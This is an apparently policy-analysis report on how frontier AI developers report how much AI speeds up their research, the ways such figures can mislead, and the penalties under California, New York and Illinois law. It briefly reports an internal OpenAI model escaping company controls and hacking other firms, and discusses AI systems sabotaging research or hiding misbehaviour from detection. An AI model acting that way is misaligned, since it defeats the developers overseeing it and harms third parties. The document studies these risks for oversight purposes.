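# Certification and penalties for inaccurate AI developer reports

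## What AI developers report about their own research, and how a report can be inaccurate

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by the computing power used in training or by revenue. These companies sell their models and also use them to build the next ones. Governments have begun to require safety reports from frontier developers, and some proposals would add figures on how much of the research AI now does or how much AI speeds it up. The company holds nearly all the evidence behind such figures, so it is hard for anyone else to check them.

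AI research and development (R&D) involves generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, writing and debugging code, running it (sometimes across many machines, while watching for failures) and analyzing the results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), "automation" means any use of AI to carry out parts of this process, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do all the research.

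Anthropic reports that AI wrote only a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. It also reports that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of the company's R&D work while people supervised only in broad terms, and that by August this share had reached 26%. Both figures appear in an essay by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose many authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

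Research speedup, unlike a share of the work, measures how many times faster a developer's AI research advances with AI help than without it. If a year's worth of unaided progress now takes eight months, the speedup is 1.5. Anthropic made a rough statement about its speedup in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

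Governments might care about this number because of a possible feedback loop in which better models do more of the research that produces still better models. Several things would slow this loop, including diminishing returns, limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that take months. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. On their central estimates, if AI did all the research and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They also worry about oversight, because people who no longer do the research lose the chance and the skill to notice problems in it.

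Outsiders could not learn much of this in time by watching the products on sale. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. According to Apollo Research's summary, a company can use these systems to automate its scarcest resource, research talent, out of sight of competitors and outside overseers.

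### The reports that exist, and the missing number

Developers already produce several kinds of report. One is the safety framework, a published document describing how a developer assesses and manages severe risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require a framework that also covers models in internal use. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found in August 2026 that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated R&D.

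Developers use incident reports to tell an agency about a safety failure after it has happened. IFP points out that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose an episode in which an internal model got past the company's controls, reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would cover models that never leave the company. A developer would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This requirement only sets a threshold for reporting, so a company could comply without ever stating how much the model speeds up research.

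The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would have developers periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. This summary would be broader, but it too could consist entirely of prose.

Companies also voluntarily publish figures on research automation itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what the two most forthcoming developers have released. Anthropic has published measures of staff productivity, AI's role in development, and its ability to oversee and interrupt its AI agents. OpenAI has published similar measures, including the pace of experiments and how often people had to step in on tasks of different lengths. In September 2026, two leading labs made such disclosures within a single week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now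 building its own successor*.

No law in force requires a frontier developer to report a figure for research speedup. IFP found minimal federal or state requirements to publicly disclose any metrics of this type. A month later, Chan, Winter and colleagues concluded that mandatory reporting frameworks either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify which indicators to report.

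### Proposals for figures on research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* contains the most detailed proposal, a set of 14 metrics. It proposes them because the existing data come mostly from benchmarks, and a model's test score is weak evidence of how much work the model takes over in a real laboratory. The metrics draw on experiments, staff surveys, monitoring of daily work, and company records. The paper also describes what can go wrong with each metric.

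| Metric | What the company would record | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Does not separate AI's contribution from other causes |
| Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up each kind of task | Subjective, and can err in either direction |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | Staff may have reputational reasons to play it down |
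| Researcher time | Hours on direct research against hours directing and checking AI | Also shifts when company priorities change |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | Systems may evade detection, so the count may be too low |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, by team | May stay high, or even rise, until automation is nearly complete |

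Because of these weaknesses, Chan, Padarath and colleagues want the metrics read together. For instance, they would worry more if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-written work also rose than if only one of these happened.

They recommend that governments set up a system of confidential reports, and name four promising metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power across activities, and computing's share of total R&D spending. The staff survey, which includes the most direct question about speedup, is not among the four, so a regulator who followed the recommendation would have to infer the speedup indirectly. The reports might also give industry-wide totals, which protect trade secrets but would hide one company's bad number.

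Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring standardized reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover, for example, the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how a company divides its spending between human staff, experiments and AI labor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, combines binding federal safety standards with assurance and transparency. In it, ARI argues that transparency is missing when only the labs can tell whether the standards still keep up with the frontier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's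 June 2026 policy blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, and have it measure "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI.

IFP wants companies to publish much of the same information and more, including the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. Yet it recommends against legal mandates for these metrics, and would reserve mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. It hopes that employees and industry bodies can restore older norms of open publication. That seems optimistic, given IFP's own finding that companies now release little or none of this information. A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop, or change what it counts, when the numbers become embarrassing.

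### Five kinds of inaccuracy

Even if a law required the number, a report could mislead in at least five ways. The differences matter because legal liability often depends on scienter, the state of mind behind a statement.

The simplest kind of inaccuracy is a false number. For example, a developer's research managers might estimate that AI speeds up their research by a factor of 3, while the company reports 1.5. Understatement in the strict sense means reporting a figure lower than the developer's own best estimate. The reported figure is compared with what the company believed because nobody can observe the true speedup directly, which would take a second copy of the company working without AI. An investigator would therefore look for internal estimates, planning documents and messages.

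A report can also mislead with accurate figures if the developer picks them for the impression they leave. The Decoder reported Anthropic's statement that its engineers' code output had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and noted that the real productivity gain was unclear. In August, the company's view was that its research was not yet moving twice as fast. Both can be true, because writing code is only one part of research. An Anthropic staff study suggests a smaller effect, since most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work. A developer could report only the delegation figure to look slow, or only the code figure to look fast. Anthropic has published all of these, so readers can at least compare them.

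A report can be inaccurate through omission even if every sentence in it is true. A developer might report the speedup from the model it sells and leave out a stronger model that only its own researchers use. Whether this breaks a rule depends on the rule's wording. If the form uses the phrase "deployed models" without defining it, the company has a decent argument that it did not have to report the internal model.

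An estimate is careless if the company believes it, or at least does not disbelieve it, without having done the work to support it. For example, Anthropic found in February 2026 that its model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Models had by then maxed out most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the finding rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, according to the evaluation group METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. This does not prove carelessness, since better evidence may not have existed at the time. But a company that filed a speedup figure based on 16 opinions, without mentioning the sample, would be careless by most standards. A penalty that covers only knowing falsehoods gives companies a reason not to work out a best estimate, because a company without one cannot report less than it.

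Even a careful company can make honest errors in its reports. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that staff may overrate an AI tool while it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it and expect more. Surveys also miss some gains because researchers stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job. If a developer ran the same careful survey every quarter, the reported speedup could level off while the true speedup kept rising.

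### Reasons to understate and reasons to overstate

Whether a company would rather overstate or understate a figure depends on who reads it. At present, reporting a high figure has few regulatory consequences for a developer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its metrics would trigger limits, and no law sets one either.

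So far, AI companies have faced few consequences for publishing their speedup figures. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, could change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. Under such a rule, a developer that reported a speedup of 3 might have to slow down while a rival that reported 1.5 carried on. The companies' present openness is therefore weak evidence of how they would report if the act passed.

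But developers also have a reason to publicize fast research, because it appeals to investors, customers and recruits. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it said that Codex was accelerating the company's own research projects (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*). Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies with strong results on research tasks to publish them for marketing and recruitment, and they warn that companies may omit weak results or report them selectively.

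A developer can face both pressures at once, and give investors a high figure and its regulator a low one. The gap would be useful evidence if both figures measured the same thing. But if the figure given to the regulator is confidential, only the regulator can compare the two. No developer has yet had to file a speedup figure, so there is no track record to judge by.

Lawmakers have six main tools for making reports accurate. Under certification, a named executive signs a statement, sometimes under oath, that the report is accurate. Criminal liability exposes the people responsible for a deliberate lie to prosecution and possibly prison. Fines apply to the company, up to either a fixed cap or a percentage of its annual revenue. In outside verification, an independent party checks the report against the company's own records. Whistleblower awards pay insiders who provide evidence that a report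 is false, which matters a good deal when that evidence stays inside the company. Credit for corrections lowers the penalty for a company that finds and fixes its own mistake, so it has less reason to hide an honest error.

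## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

All six tools depend on someone being able to estimate a developer's research speedup accurately enough to tell when a reported figure is wrong. This is hard because programmers misjudge how much AI speeds them up even on single tasks, and a company-wide figure depends on choices that honest analysts could make differently.

### One set of facts, several speedups

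Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast at a company whose researchers spend 40% of their time on it. The rest of their work (reading, planning experiments, waiting for results, arguing about what the results mean) takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 60 days of other work plus 8 days of coding, or 68 days. The same facts therefore give a speedup of 5 for coding and 100/68, or about 1.47, for the research as a whole. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 60 days, so the overall speedup could never exceed about 1.67.

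The share of code that AI writes is also different from the speedup. Even if AI wrote every line at this company, the speedup would still be 1.47. At another company, AI might write every line and the work might go no faster than before, because people spend so long checking and repairing the code.

The 1.47 figure is also based on the assumption that researchers do the same mix of work as before, only faster. In practice, people do more of whatever has become easier, such as experiments they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works through economic models that allow for this. In the simplest, Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output is multiplied by the coding speedup raised to the power of coding's share of their time. With the numbers above, that is 5 to the power of 0.4, or about 1.90. A developer could therefore truthfully report either 1.47 or 1.90 from the same records.

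Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which faster coding does not provide. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, with computing power held fixed, the speedup in overall progress equals the multiple by which researchers' output grows, raised to the power of 0.55. Under that rule, the 1.47 falls to about 1.24. A company that wanted to look slow could report 1.24, and one that wanted to attract investors could advertise 5, without either making up a number.

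### Programmers' sense of their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) compared programmers' estimates of how much AI sped them up with the results of a randomized trial. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. They forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

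For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterward that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. They had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but if they had filed a speedup figure, they would have reported 1.25. The measured value was 0.84, which means AI slowed them down.

The slowdown finding is out of date because it describes the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and gathered data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

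METR does not trust these numbers much either, because the trial's design no longer worked well. A growing share of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others from taking part. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long each task had taken.

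A frontier developer that ran such a trial on its own researchers would have the same trouble, and probably worse. The more AI helps, the more each task done without it slows the company down. By the time the speedup is large enough to worry a regulator, few companies would want to accept that delay to get the comparison.

Surveys are cheaper, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made them 3 times faster but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, a company could lower its result by telling staff about the 2025 trial before the survey. It could also raise the result by asking about speed instead of value.

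Activity logs don't rely on people's opinions, but someone still has to choose which activity to count. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

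### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic in 2026 range from about 2x to 52x, depending on what each source counted. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware, Kwa, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an account of METR's work inside the company.

| Figure | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 52 times | Speed of training code after an AI model improves it (April) | Internal test of a model that was then unreleased |
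| 12 times | Staff members' speed at their own work (October) | Emoji votes in informal Slack polls |
| 8 times | Code merged per person per day (second quarter) | Company records, compared with 2021–2024 |
| 4 times | Staff members' own output (March) | Median answer in a staff survey |
| 1.97 times | Acceleration implied by one of the company's leading indicators (August) | METR's calculation from a private company report |
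| 1.9 times | Growth rate of benchmark scores since October 2025 | METR's analysis of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |

Anthropic concedes that lines of code are a poor proxy for output and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, Tom's Hardware reported. Kwa still used the figure to estimate the gain in research output per person. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas model implies that 8 times the code yields the square root of 8, or about 2.83, times the research output. The estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 over the range Kwa finds plausible for how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other.

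The bigger doubt is whether each line of code still does as much as it used to. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, which is Kwa's rough central value, then the company really produces about 4.4 times as much as before. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than delicate code, researchers' output then rises by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also be writing a lot of barely useful code because it now takes them so little effort. Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, and notes that others at METR disagree.

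Greenblatt's rule converts the 2.83 to about 1.77 for the company's research as a whole. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling, though the company did not publish its method.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted an outside estimate. By Brinsa's account, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimate was 1.9, but other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

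The estimate also depends on which of the company's own models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the acceleration at about 1.7 in an earlier document, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with a company that has no AI. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken at face value, that would mean that if the pace of research doubled, AI alone sped it up by a factor of roughly 1.8. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period, so the speedup over working without AI is presumably higher. If a reporting form did not specify the baseline, the company could choose its own.

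In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said only that its speedup was below 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording matched the central estimate, so it was not strictly an understatement, but readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

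That difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss looks like a firmer measure because it is calculated without relying on anyone's opinion. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. To calculate the loss on a text, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better predictions.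 A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI published its own record of this measure, also called log-perplexity, on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a common measure for developers and acknowledged that the numbers would help competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stood. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

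Two days later METR published an analysis of the record, which covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that research sped up sevenfold. The earlier period is a misleading baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Some of the recent drop may also come from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power, which would help separate the effect of better methods from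 that of more computing power.

The measurement itself is also somewhat uncertain. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift a per-token average, and it admits that its sample of test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own loss curve and a list of objections. The main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve problems. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, gives two examples. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's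 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game, since a developer can change it by rearranging training or reformatting the test. And if regulators capped loss, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how regulators measure it and its rivals, but the OpenAI examples support the main objection well enough.

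In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (interval 35% to 75%). If the same pattern holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a regulator who watched only loss might miss about half of the progress.

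An advantage of loss over a staff survey is that someone else can repeat the measurement. An inspector with access to a model could run it on text that the developer had never seen. The result would show how well the model predicts text, but not how much AI contributed to the improvement.

### Records for checking a speedup figure

Outsiders can measure a little of this without a company's cooperation. The research group Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. By these estimates, on a small but growing fraction of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. But the study covers only engineering on one product, so it provides little evidence about research on unreleased models.

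To check a reported speedup properly, an outsider would need to determine whether the company believed the figure and whether it had good grounds to. The first question requires internal documents, including earlier drafts of the report and the forecasts managers use to plan hiring and buy computing power. The second requires records of the research itself.

| Record | What an outsider could check with it |
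|---|---|
| Survey questions, sample and individual answers | Whether wording or choice of staff moved the result |
| Researchers' hours by activity, before and after AI | How much weight a coding speedup deserves |
| Samples of code with their history | Whether more lines mean more working software |
| Date on which staff could first use each internal model | Whether the report leaves out the strongest models |
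| Loss and benchmark scores, with the test files | Whether someone else gets the same scores |
| Computing power and headcount by project | How much progress came from bigger budgets or more people |

METR got much of this at Anthropic. The list that Mowshowitz quotes includes pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own speedup analyses and forecasts, and interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

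Readers of the published assessment cannot repeat the exercise, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. That would let more people check the figures, but the public still could not.

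Even with its access, METR could not narrow its estimate much beyond 1.3 to 3. An inspector with the same access could probably catch a company that reported 1.1 when the evidence pointed to 3. If the company lowered its figure from 2 to 1.7, the inspector could detect the change only from a written internal estimate, not from the research records. A company that expects inspectors may prefer not to write such an estimate.

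## US frontier AI laws: false-statement rules and capped penalties

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. None of these laws requires developers to report a research speedup figure, or requires an executive to sign a report or swear to it. A developer that understated its speedup would probably break them only if the figure counted as a statement about catastrophic risk. Even then, the penalty for a first violation could be no more than $1 million.

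### What developers must report

California's SB 53 is the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use much of the same wording.

All three laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but only large ones can be fined for breaking it. A heavily funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore lie about catastrophic risk without being fined under any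 of the three laws.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. They don't have to publish this summary for a model that only their own researchers use, because the laws define "deploy" as making a model available to third parties.

Large developers cover their internal use of models in a confidential document instead. Every three months, or on some other reasonable schedule, they must send a state agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. A research speedup figure would most naturally go in this summary. But a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize, and a company that has made one can decide which numbers to include. California also lets the developer choose the schedule, while New York requires the agency to agree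 to it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework duty from 2028) |
| Agency that receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
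| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Penalty for uncorrected false registration details | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law has no such express bar, though only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty.

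California's Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use summaries, but the power to sue over them belongs to the Attorney General. The office may share incident reports and employees' reports with other parts of government, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries. The office must also limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and it must review incident reports but is not required to review the summaries. The Attorney General may therefore never see a false speedup figure without some other reason to ask for it.

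New York handles this better. Its agency may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Illinois makes its attorney general jointly responsible for keeping internal-use reports secure, which suggests the office will have access to them.

### The ban and its good-faith exception

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have almost identical bans. The bans apply to any statement, so one made in a blog post or an interview could break the law, just as one in a filing could.

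The ban does not use words such as "knowingly" or "recklessly". The company's state of mind matters only under an exception, which protects a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The company has to meet both conditions.

Suppose a developer surveys its staff carefully and reports a speedup of 1.5, but later evidence shows that the true value was closer to 2.5. The exception should protect the developer because it believed the figure and had decent grounds for it. If it had only asked a handful of managers informally, it might still have believed the figure, but it would struggle to show that the figure was reasonable.

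The good-faith requirement matters when a company picks a defensible method for a bad reason. In the earlier example, the same facts gave speedups of 1.24, 1.47 and 1.90, depending on the model used. A developer whose managers believed 1.90 might report 1.24 to stay below a threshold. The developer could defend the arithmetic, but internal messages about the threshold would undermine its claim of good faith. The state would still have to prove that 1.24 was false or misleading, which would be harder if the developer had explained its method.

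This is closer to a negligence standard than to a fraud standard. It gives a company less reason to avoid working out a best estimate, since publishing a number without doing that work is itself unreasonable. The laws do not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. The burden of proof could decide a case, because the company holds the surveys, drafts and messages that would show whether it met the standard.

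Critics worry that the ban will make companies say less. One objection in the LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* was that companies could lower their legal risk by avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk altogether. This is not much of a worry for required reports, since a company that files nothing faces the same maximum fine as one that files something false. But Anthropic and OpenAI publish their speedup figures voluntarily, so a cautious legal department could advise dropping them. The good-faith exception should somewhat reassure an honest company, though the company may still have to argue in court about what was reasonable.

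### Whether the ban covers an understated speedup

The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
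- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Faster research is not on the list, so a developer could argue that "AI makes our research 1.5 times as fast" is a statement about productivity, unrelated to catastrophic risk. That argument would probably succeed if the sentence appeared in an advertisement for a coding tool.

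It would be much weaker if the company itself had linked the two. Anthropic, for example, uses a doubling of its pace of research as a threshold in assessing the risks of automated R&D. If a developer put such a threshold in its published framework, estimated internally that its speedup was 3, and told the state it was 1.5, the false figure would concern both its management of catastrophic risk and its compliance with its own framework. If the framework called for extra safeguards above the threshold and the company skipped them, that would be a separate violation.

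The laws therefore put the most pressure on developers that commit to specific numbers, so a company could reduce its exposure by leaving numbers out of its framework. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which leaves a little less room for vagueness. But both laws let the company choose the thresholds, and neither requires a threshold for research speedup.

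Materiality is another obstacle. The laws do not define it, but a statement is usually material if it could affect the decision of someone relying on it. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to halt research or restrict a model, so a developer could claim that its false figure was immaterial because the office would have done nothing differently. The Attorney General could answer that the office collects these summaries to notice danger, and that a figure on the wrong side of the company's own threshold plainly matters. If the threshold were 2, the difference between 1.7 and 2.1 might be material even if the larger difference between 3 and 4 were not.

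The word "misleading" extends the ban to some statements that are literally true. For example, a developer could accurately report that most of its staff can fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, but give a false impression by omitting its own estimate that research is moving three times as fast. Anthropic's public estimate of "below 2" in August was merely vague, and the company would have a strong good-faith defense because its private central estimate was also below 2.

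False-statement rules are harder to apply to omissions. If a developer reports the speedup from its commercial model and does not mention a stronger internal one, the state would have to show that readers would assume the figure covered both. If the developer reports no speedup at all, there is no statement to call misleading. Lawmakers could close some of this gap by adding a short ban on omitting material facts. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would require certain developers to certify to the Attorney General that they had made an agreement with a federal agency, and it would ban false statements, misleading statements and omissions of material fact in that certification.

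Even a clear lie would be hard to prove without an internal document that contains a different number. The laws help slightly by requiring developers that redact a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. They have no similar rule for survey answers, activity logs or earlier drafts of a confidential summary.

New York has the simplest way to fix the main gap. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. The RAISE Act specifically lets the department consider new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The department could probably use this power to require a speedup figure, with a standard definition and baseline, without new legislation. California's and Illinois's laws have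 no comparable clause.

Such a rule would also give the state another legal argument. A large developer that fails to transmit "a compliant document" faces the same fines, and the good-faith exception covers only the ban on false statements. If the rule required an accurate figure, the state could argue that a false one made the whole document noncompliant, without having to show that the figure was about catastrophic risk. But a company that made an honest mistake might also lose its protection, so the department would need to write its own exception for careful estimates.

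### Counting violations

The fines are "per violation", but the laws do not define how to count violations when a company repeats one false figure. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 3 and it reports 1.5 in four quarterly summaries, its framework and two blog posts. Even assuming that all seven count as statements about catastrophic risk, the laws do not specify whether the developer has committed one violation or seven.

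| How a court counts | California maximum | New York maximum | Illinois maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false figure is one violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each of the seven statements is a violation | $7 million | $19 million | $19 million |

Across the three states, the same conduct could lead to total penalties of $3 million or $45 million. The higher total includes $19 million each in New York and Illinois, from one violation at $1 million and six at $3 million each. That amount depends on counting a repeated statement as a "subsequent" violation even if all seven appear in the same lawsuit. If "subsequent" means after a court has found a first violation, the maximum in each of those two states drops to $7 million.

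The laws forbid making "a statement", which gives some support to counting each false statement as a separate violation. Counting them separately seems especially fair for the quarterly summaries, since each one gives the company a new chance to check its number. But the size of each fine depends on severity, so a court could instead treat the repetition as a single, more serious violation. The state might also try to charge one summary twice, as a false statement and as a noncompliant document.

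A false figure left on a website for a year probably does not count as a new violation each day. New York and Illinois both set a daily penalty for false information in the disclosure statement that a large developer must file, which covers matters such as its owners, addresses and contacts. A false address could cost a developer $365,000 over a year. The ban on false risk statements has no daily penalty, and a court would have good reason to think the drafters left it out on purpose.

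The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 1, 2027, so courts there cannot have settled any of this. Of the three states, only California has had a law in effect under which an enforcement action was possible so far.

### How the penalties came down

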